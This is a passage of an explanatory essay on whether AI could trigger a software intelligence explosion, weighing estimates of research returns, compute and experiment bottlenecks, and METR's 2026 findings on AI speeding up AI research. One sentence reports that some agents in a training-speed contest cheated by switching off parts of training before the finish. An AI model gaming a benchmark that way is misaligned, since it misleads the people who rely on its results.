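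Eth and Davidson relied mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which had unusually good data. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field gave a median estimate of 1.4 for *r*, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of planning problem), 1.6 for systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

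They also tried a much cruder calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. The ratio of these rates is 4, and they advised readers to take it with "an especially large grain of salt".

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate of *r* for two reasons. First, developers improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them on particular tasks, and these gains multiply those from more efficient training. Second, better software gives AI new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out. Each of these might double *r*, so their best guess became 1 to 4. But in all the historical data, researchers had more computing power every year, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stays fixed.

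Davidson and Thomas Houlden made these adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Starting from 1.4, they moved their estimate:

- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models;
- up to 4, for improvements made after the main training run;
- down to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing;
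- down to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick off the easy gains that appear at each new scale of hardware;
- down to 1.2, because returns would probably have worsened by 2030 as software got closer to its limits.

The upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate and the downward ones cut it by more than two thirds, so it ends up close to where it began. Each adjustment involves judgement. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2.

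Because they were so unsure, they used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts about 58 per cent of the probability above 1. Their estimate of about a 60 per cent chance that progress would at first accelerate therefore just reflects their choice of range.

### Three years or ten years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after full automation. In their scenario, a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assumed this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Training efficiency could then improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching its limit, and *r* would fall steadily to zero along the way. They estimated the distance to the limit from a comparison with human learning, and called this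 distance a massive remaining uncertainty.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They counted progress from software and computing power together, and assumed that each had recently contributed half. Three years of such progress in one year therefore means six years' worth of software improvements.

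The odds of getting three years of progress in one depend less on *r* than one might expect. At the median, software progress becomes eight times as fast as soon as AI takes over the research. Since software has supplied only half of recent progress, overall progress becomes about four times as fast. Even if *r* were exactly 1 and the pace never changed after that, the company would get about four years of progress in one. Getting ten years in one is harder because it takes either an unusually large initial jump or an *r* that stays well above 1 for a long time.

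At their median settings, an *r* of 1.2 also hardly accelerates progress, because each doubling of software takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before. *r* falls as software improves. It reaches 1 after training efficiency has risen roughly 70-fold, and progress slows from then on. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the leader's abilities rise so steeply that a week's lead is decisive, requires much higher returns. Davidson and Houlden thought that 30 years of progress in one year would take either enormous further efficiency gains or a radically new approach to AI.

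### Language models and OpenAI's payroll

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) of Epoch AI repeated the exercise with language models, the kind of AI most likely to automate research. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimate of *r* was 1.89 for language models (90 per cent range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for image recognition (0.73 to 2.09). They also looked at systems that learn by trial and error. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculated that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

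Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort from computing spending and staff numbers instead of paper counts. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth, as the equation requires, gives an *r* of about 0.96. This implies that progress would slow very gradually, whereas their estimate from paper counts for the same kind of AI implies an explosion.

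Neither method accounts for the case where AI labour grows but computing power for experiments doesn't. Under one standard assumption, including this case would cut all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates by two thirds, to below 1.

### Efficiency and capability

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The equation implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli found this implausible, and therefore split AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it already does.

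An explosion requires AI to become more efficient and to take over new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. If it only takes over new tasks, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more work. Tadepalli calculated a separate return for each. Both returns must be above 1 for an explosion, and the lower one determines how strongly progress eventually accelerates.

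He combined four published estimates of efficiency growth into a figure of about 2.5-fold a year. He gave half the weight to a study of how much less computing power open models need to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. The number of staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. These growth rates give a return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. On the central estimate, doubling the cumulative effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress would slow if that factor were below 2.

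Tadepalli measured capability using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds in half of its attempts. This length, the AI's *time horizon*, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated that a little under half of the growth came from software, and that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60 per cent figure depends on how much research consists of long tasks, and he had only 15 timed tasks longer than four hours. When he included all tasks longer than an hour, the figure dropped to about 30 per cent.

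Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. In 37 per cent, only the return on efficiency was too low. He stressed that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, much of which is poor. He was more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Its return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. There were no explosions in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

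His model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It counts AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research only as a gain in efficiency, though such AI could make an explosion more likely. Some tasks in his model always need people, whereas the other estimates describe what happens once no tasks do.

| What the estimate covers | Central value | Range | Measure of effort | Source |
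|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image recognition systems | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Researchers | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI |
| Training image recognition systems | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| All AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Researchers, then adjusted by judgement | Davidson and Houlden |
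| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Staff at leading companies | Tadepalli |

### Why nobody can pin *r* down

All but one of these ranges include 1, and the exception relies on paper counts to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill explained why this is a poor measure. Many people at AI companies train models and never publish. A count of language papers also misses work in other fields that contributed to language models. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work on image recognition. Adding all the image recognition papers would not help much, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

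Counting only company staff has the opposite problem, since companies also use ideas from universities and from each other. The choice of whom to count greatly affects the estimate. Staff numbers at the leading companies have more than doubled each year, but Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year. If he had divided his efficiency growth by the sector-wide rate, his 1.07 would have become about 4.4.

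Measures of progress vary even more. One of Tadepalli's four sources for efficiency growth is a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes that help more as models get bigger. Only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. If used alone, that smaller factor would put the return on efficiency at about 0.1, and the study of open models alone would put it at about 1.4.

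The data also usually include only a single average growth rate for software, so researchers have to assume that progress was steady. Ho and Whitfill thought that the arrival of models that reason at length before answering may have sped up progress.

Even with better data, the equation might not describe an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion effort would grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, although some discoveries have to come one after another. It also counts researchers, while most people who worry about an intelligence explosion have smarter researchers in mind. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would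 contribute very little. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers an AI twice as smart would be worth, and the answer could raise or lower *r*.

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had learned most of what they could from historical statistics and should run experiments. A company could give randomly chosen groups of researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, or measure how much of the apparent improvement in software comes from better training data. The most informative tests need as much computing power as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies also have the best records of who worked on what.

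### AI research at the leading companies in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of AI research and development. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI says it uses code-writing agents to help train, evaluate and secure its future models, and Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. But GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI could do in hours or days.

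Shares of code and tasks do not measure how much faster the research goes. If AI does the easiest 80 per cent of the coding and people spend most of their time on other work, the gain could be small. METR therefore tried to measure the pace of progress. From August to October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

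*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

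Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the people who saw that evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She concludes from her reading of METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

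The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's estimate to work out how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. The group now expects that AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather keep its AIs than the world's best human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

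### Why a speed-up does not show that *r* is above 1

More research effort makes progress faster whatever *r* is. In the growth equation, the immediate effect of extra effort depends only on λ, while β determines how quickly the benefit wears off. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, doubling research labour makes software progress about 1.23 times as fast. AI that multiplied a company's research labour by six would then speed up software progress by a factor of 1.7, whether *r* was 0.5 or 3.

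Some of the current acceleration also comes from AI taking over tasks from people, as it would if its share of the work rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent. That can continue only until AI does all the work. After that, research effort on fixed computers can grow only as fast as the software improves, so a company's progress could accelerate until full automation and then slow down. *r* describes growth after full automation on fixed computers, and Anthropic's computers were not fixed either.

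*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as having seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) This is some evidence against a very low *r*. But a growing supply of AI labour can hide diminishing returns for a while, as more engineers did in the chip industry. Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. Cotra calculated that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the estimates of *r* don't settle whether it does.

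Direct evidence would require several consecutive doublings of software efficiency after full automation. Suppose the first takes three months. Ignoring duplicated work, the second would take about four months with an *r* of 0.7, about 2.7 months with an *r* of 1.2, and a little under two months with an *r* of 3. METR had far better access to a leading company than most outsiders, yet its estimates of the pace differed by more than a factor of two depending on the analysis. With measurements that rough, nobody could distinguish an *r* of 1.2 from an *r* of 0.9 after one or two doublings, and by then the software would already be two to four times as efficient.

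## What could hold research back: waiting, experiments and computing power

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg attributed the slow progress of AI to serial bottlenecks: insights are rare, and researchers have to finish one experiment before starting the next. This explanation is a problem for the rest of the overhang argument, which expects research to speed up sharply once human-level AI exists, because AIs doing research would also need insights and experimental results.

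More workers could still speed up research if a single missing insight had held everything back and the improvements after it were ordinary engineering. That may be so, but the field had been short of insights for half a century, which gives some reason to doubt that only one was missing.

Speed is a better answer, because faster minds shorten every step that consists of thinking. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of research, each with a month of thought followed by a month-long training run. People finish in 20 months. AIs that think 30 times as fast need one day of thought per round and finish in about ten months and ten days. Even infinitely fast thinkers would need ten months. To do much better, the AIs would have to shorten the runs or need fewer of them, for instance by choosing experiments so well that they learn as much from four runs as from ten. The possible speed-up therefore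 depends on how much of AI research is spent waiting, and how much of that waiting a cleverer researcher could avoid.

### Discoveries that have to come in order

Yudkowsky used the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that have to happen one after another. The jet plane had to come after the internal combustion engine, and the transistor after the discovery of electricity. He saw the same pattern at Intel, which had not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast. Research cost the company about 17 per cent of its sales, so doubling it would have been painful but possible. He inferred that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that build on the current ones.

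Shulman, who read a draft, pointed out that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made outside the company. With twice the staff, researchers might also have duplicated each other's work. Intel's hiring suggests that it expected poor returns from extra researchers, but the reason is unclear.

Yudkowsky estimated that a processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 trillion steps one after another in a day. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would contain only about a trillion remarks. A processor step, such as a multiplication, is much simpler than a remark, so the comparison doesn't measure how fast an AI would think. Yudkowsky accepted that the first advanced AI might be slow if it already needed a large share of the available hardware, but he still expected AI to think very fast at some stage.

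He also suggested that a field is short of thinking time if its laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. If the instruments were the scarce resource, somebody would keep them running, as astronomers and particle physicists do. Doubling the speed of every astronomer, he wrote, would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Most laboratories do close at night, so by this test most research must be limited by thinking time.

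AI research in 2026 does badly on this test. Its instruments are chips, which are so scarce and expensive that companies have good reason to run them all night. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up roughly two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. In this respect the field looks more like astronomy than like the laboratories Yudkowsky had in mind, although AI researchers can often redesign an experiment to use less computing, while astronomers usually need more telescope time to see a fainter galaxy.

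### How many researchers can work at once

Running more copies of an AI helps only if they can divide the work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between making things and discovering them. A manufacturer with twice the workers, machines and land can make twice as many robots by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery.

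The growth equation behind *r* allows for some duplicated work, but in it each doubling of the number of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell thinks this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

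He therefore adds a quantity he calls *parallelization technology*, which is whatever lets researchers split up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and put the results together. A good simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents also counts. The useful research effort is the smaller of two amounts: the effort available and the effort this technology can coordinate. If a company can run 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the other 19.9 million add nothing until coordination improves.

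What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly this ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard result holds, and *r* decides the matter.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology under study improves, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

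Hardly anybody has studied which of these applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and watching for the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

AIs should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that the switch to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. But identical copies share their blind spots. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

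### Three months of training

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to wait for a training run. Each step of training starts from the model that the previous step produced, so a company with more chips can do more work within a step, or run more experiments side by side, but it still has to complete the steps in order. It also cannot skip training by trying every possible model at once. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion models to try.

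A frontier training run can take three months or more. If nobody can shorten it and every new generation of AI needs one, there can be at most four generations a year. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, capability grows 16-fold in a year, and if each is ten times as capable, it grows 10,000-fold. A minimum time per generation allows extremely fast growth, but not endless acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such a minimum as a particularly likely reason for the acceleration to end.

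Chan and colleagues describe two ways around the wait. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, as they already do, or train more efficiently to reach a given level of ability sooner. If a discovery halves the computing needed, the same chips can produce an equally good model in about six weeks instead of three months. But a developer might use the saved computing to train a better model instead, and then the wait would be as long as before. There is no direct evidence of how much either method can help.

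### Slow instruments and old data

Improving AI software requires few physical instruments, but improving chips does require them, as do most of the other technologies that a leading AI might try to invent. Yudkowsky compared slow instruments to the delayed neutrons that slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. An AI might think a problem through in minutes and then wait weeks for an experimental result, so the speed of its instruments would limit its growth.

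He replied first that nobody had much reason to build faster instruments while human brains were the slowest part of research, and that money would go into instruments once they became the slowest part. He conceded that building an instrument still takes longer than rewriting an algorithm. His second reply was that existing data may support many more conclusions than people have drawn from it. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century might have needed a long time to make advanced tools, but a modern one would start with an enormous stock of measurements. He imagined a whole civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, drawing every possible inference from each piece of data and planning the quickest route to better equipment.

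A program trained on existing measurements did later succeed at predicting protein structures. But Yudkowsky himself mentioned theoretical results suggesting that a learner that can ask its own questions learns at a fundamentally different rate from one that sees only the answers to other people's questions. Old data can replace an experiment only if someone recorded the right measurements, and an AI with a new idea about chip materials may find that nobody has recorded the ones it needs.

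AI development also needs data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research well, because an agent can change a training program and quickly see whether the program improved. In biology, the feedback may have to come from slower and more expensive experiments. An AI could therefore improve much faster at AI research than at biology.

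### Sandberg's seven limits

Sandberg thought the question was still open. After a workshop on intelligence explosions, he asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and offered seven candidates: economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth and the speed of light. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and his fellow AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to answer all seven.

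They noted that funding for general AI was weak and correctly predicted an investment boom like the one that set off the growth of the internet in the late 1990s.

Loosemore and Goertzel argued that experiments were not yet limiting the speed of research, because companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that experiments take too long. It would be a strange coincidence, they reasoned, if research had reached the limits of scientific talent and experimental speed at the same time, so experiments must allow research to go faster than it does now. This reasoning is sound, but the limit could still be close. If experiments allowed research to go at most three times as fast as it does now, companies would have the same complaints, and the hundredfold or thousandfold increase that Loosemore and Goertzel were defending would not happen. Besides, AI companies do complain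 about a shortage of chips.

They argued that an AI unable to improve its own complicated code could move to faster hardware instead. This does little to support the 2010 argument, which already assumes that hardware is plentiful and ideas are scarce.

They dismissed bandwidth between AIs as a limit on research, arguing that AI research contains so many separate problems that no AI would ever sit idle waiting to communicate with another. Trammell's ceiling on coordination directly challenges this argument, and they offered no estimate that would settle the question.

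Part of the disagreement comes from a broad definition of "explosion". Loosemore and Goertzel were willing to call it an explosion "of sorts" if AI took a century to climb from the human level to a thousand times that. Several of their answers adequately support a claim like that but fall far short of showing that a week's lead is decisive.

### Can thinking replace computing?

Most experiments in AI research are computations, so a fixed supply of chips could limit progress unless AI researchers can make up for it. A careful researcher can choose better experiments or test ideas on small models first. If this works well enough, labour and computing are *substitutes*, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If every promising idea eventually needs a large test, they are *complements*, and extra researchers have to wait for computing time.

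Suppose a company has one unit of labour and one of computing power, the two count equally, and research runs at speed 1. AI then multiplies the labour by 100 while the computing power stays the same. How much research speeds up depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). The two inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

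| How labour and computing combine | σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | infinite | 50.5 | unlimited |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Whichever is smaller | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for self-improving software. If σ is above 1, a high enough *r* produces runaway growth. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and growth runs away only if each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. If discoveries did get easier in this way, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

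They then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four AI developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. The method assumes that companies choose the mix of staff and computing that gets the research done most cheaply. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more of it per employee, and the size of that increase shows how easily one can replace the other.

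Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing per employee, so they spend a larger share of their budget on computing even though it has become relatively cheaper.

Whitfill and Wu's other estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing. Testing an idea on something close to the best model takes more computing as the best models grow, so they divided each company's research computing by the computing it used for training. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

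The two results conflict because the price of the second input relative to wages moves in opposite directions. Raw computing became much cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would with a substitute for labor. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive, and companies still spent a larger share on them, as they would with something they could not replace.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio between research and training computing from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warned that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their staff numbers include people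 who do no research. But if raw computing were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

### How high the ceiling is

Automation could still speed up research substantially even if research labour and computing power are complements. Tom Davidson had examined the objection before these estimates appeared, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* With mild complementarity (a σ of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs working on today's chips would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A company could fall short of that ceiling and still make decades of progress in a year or two.

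The ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. It is about 30 if labour and computing count equally, but less than 8 if computing counts for two thirds and σ stays the same. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, it is only 2.

Chan and colleagues list several ways in which AI researchers might escape the limit. They might get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, turn to methods that need less computing, or find algorithms that need no experiments at all. Doubling the efficiency of software also lets the same chips run twice as many tests on models of a given ability. The benefit disappears if the company makes its best model correspondingly more capable, because a test close to the frontier then needs as much computing as before. A company in a hurry could hold its best model at the same level for a while, use the freed computing power for research, and scale up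 afterwards. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate comes from a period when frontier training runs kept growing, so it is weak evidence about a company that did this.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Whether small experiments are good enough depends partly on what kind of ideas are left to find. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs and compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for handling text. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. But one standard method of adjusting a model during training seemed to have the same advantage over another at every size.

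A researcher who compared the two designs only on small models would have found a useful improvement and missed most of its value, which supports the view that important ideas need large tests. However, the advantage was already growing within the range that Gundlach's team tested, so someone who tried both designs at several small sizes could have noticed the trend and projected it to larger ones. AI developers routinely make such projections, but the method works less well when an idea has no effect below a certain size.

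Chan and colleagues warn that the historical estimates of *r* may be too high for a software intelligence explosion, because gains that depend on growing computing power would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

### The tasks that people still do

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that take a day each, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. The project now takes one day instead of ten, and it will still take one day if the AI becomes a thousand times cleverer at its nine tasks. This is Amdahl's law again, with tasks in place of processors. The task that has not improved limits the speed of the whole project.

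Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, put numbers on this. (He is not the Charles Jones of the growth equation.) He treats research as a large set of tasks and takes a harmonic mean over them, so that the slowest tasks weigh most. Machines initially account for a third of research spending. With a fixed budget, he calculated how much faster research would go if machines became infinitely good:

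- at half of the tasks machines already do, 1.44 times as fast;
- at all the tasks machines already do, 2.25 times as fast;
- at those and a quarter of the tasks people do, 4 times as fast;
- at those and 90 per cent of the tasks people do, 225 times as fast.

The last figure is so large because the researchers move to the tasks that remain. When machines take over nine tenths of their tasks, people have a tenth as many to do and can put ten times as much effort into each, which makes research 100 times as fast. The machines' tasks no longer take any time or money, which accounts for the remaining factor of 2.25. This assumes that extra effort speeds up the tasks that are left. If the last tenth consists of waiting for a training run, extra effort doesn't shorten it, and the gain is closer to the tenfold one in the simple example.

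Tadepalli derived a similar ceiling for AI research. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed the human workforce multiplied by 1/*h*^(1/(1 − σ)), where *h* is the share of tasks that still need people and σ now measures how well one task can replace another. With a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times the human workforce when a tenth of the tasks need people, and 10,000 times when a hundredth do. The acceleration therefore ends eventually if *h* stays fixed, but the ceiling rises as *h* shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

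Jones has some evidence that bottlenecks are strong. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields found complementarity in all of them, and the harmonic mean fitted the typical field well. That study varied the people on a team, though, not the machines. In Jones's own work, inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis takes his computer a minute and would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly that much. He thinks the prospects are better in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research is a kind of software design that spends unusually heavily on experiments, so it falls somewhere between those fields and the ones with stronger bottlenecks.

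### Apples within reach

Jones's model counts tasks that AI can or cannot do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, look at discoveries that AI can or cannot make. They compare improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. A human can reach any apple, slowly. A robot picks faster and more cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. If *h* is the share of apples within its reach, then

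share of apples left = *h* × e^(−human effort − robot effort) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−human effort)

where each kind of effort counts both the money spent and how quickly it finds apples. Robot effort appears only in the first term, so no amount of it touches the upper branches.

Suppose the robot can reach 60 per cent of the apples, and people alone pick a tenth of the remaining apples each month. The robot strips the lower branches almost immediately, which would have taken people nearly nine months. People then pick the other 40 per cent at the same rate as before, a tenth of what is left each month, so the robot saves those nine months only once. A second robot of the same height wouldn't help, because it could only reach the branches the first had already stripped.

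Cunningham and Shetty of METR thought that the agents of March 2026 could improve a well-optimised algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Their example was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One new training method devised by people cut the time by 21 per cent. Two contributions from AI systems, which applied standard programming tricks, cut it by about 1 per cent each. In another project, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept around 20, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. The researcher who ran the project said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking.

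METR tested agents on the same contest in July. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents were better value than people only up to a few thousand dollars of spending, while people had put in an estimated $250,000 worth of work. Some agents cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and developers have released several stronger generations since. METR (2026) warned that benchmark problems are often unlike frontier research, so an agent may do well on them without being able to improve the algorithms that companies use.

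AI is becoming able to solve harder research problems, as OpenAI's AI showed when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that October. But a computer can check a proof without training anything. Cunningham and Shetty thought the main training run would be among the hardest parts of AI development for agents to improve, because it is slow and expensive to find out whether a change works at full scale. If so, some of the work is hard to automate because experiments are too expensive, and a cheaper way to test ideas would both reduce that expense and make the work easier to automate.

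In this model, too, AI can start to improve itself without human help, but only if the apples (research discoveries) that it picks raise the next robot by more than the last one was raised. In terms of METR's time horizon, each doubling of the length of task an agent can do must lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many discoveries remain at each level of difficulty, and nobody knows how many there are at the hardest levels.

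### Which obstacles would end the acceleration

An obstacle ends the acceleration if it does not change while the software improves. Two examples are a minimum time for each round and a fixed set of tasks that only people can do. Either might not take effect until research had already become many times faster. The same is true of limits on computing power if the complementarity is mild.

The need for near-frontier experiments is the most serious obstacle to an explosion. If σ is close to zero and experiments must grow with the best models, even fully automating research would speed it up very little with a fixed stock of chips. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace does not rule this out, because the company was adding chips at the same time.

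Researchers can work directly on some obstacles, such as poor coordination, slow instruments, missing data and unreliable small experiments. Each would probably delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it, unless the improvements came more slowly than the supply of AI researchers grew.

A delay may hold back a leader that is only a week ahead as much as a permanent barrier would. A three-month training run lasts 13 times as long as the lead in Yudkowsky's scenario. To turn that lead into a decisive one, the leader would have to get nearly all its gains from changes that don't require such a run, new instruments or new chips.

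## How a lead grows, and whether rivals catch up

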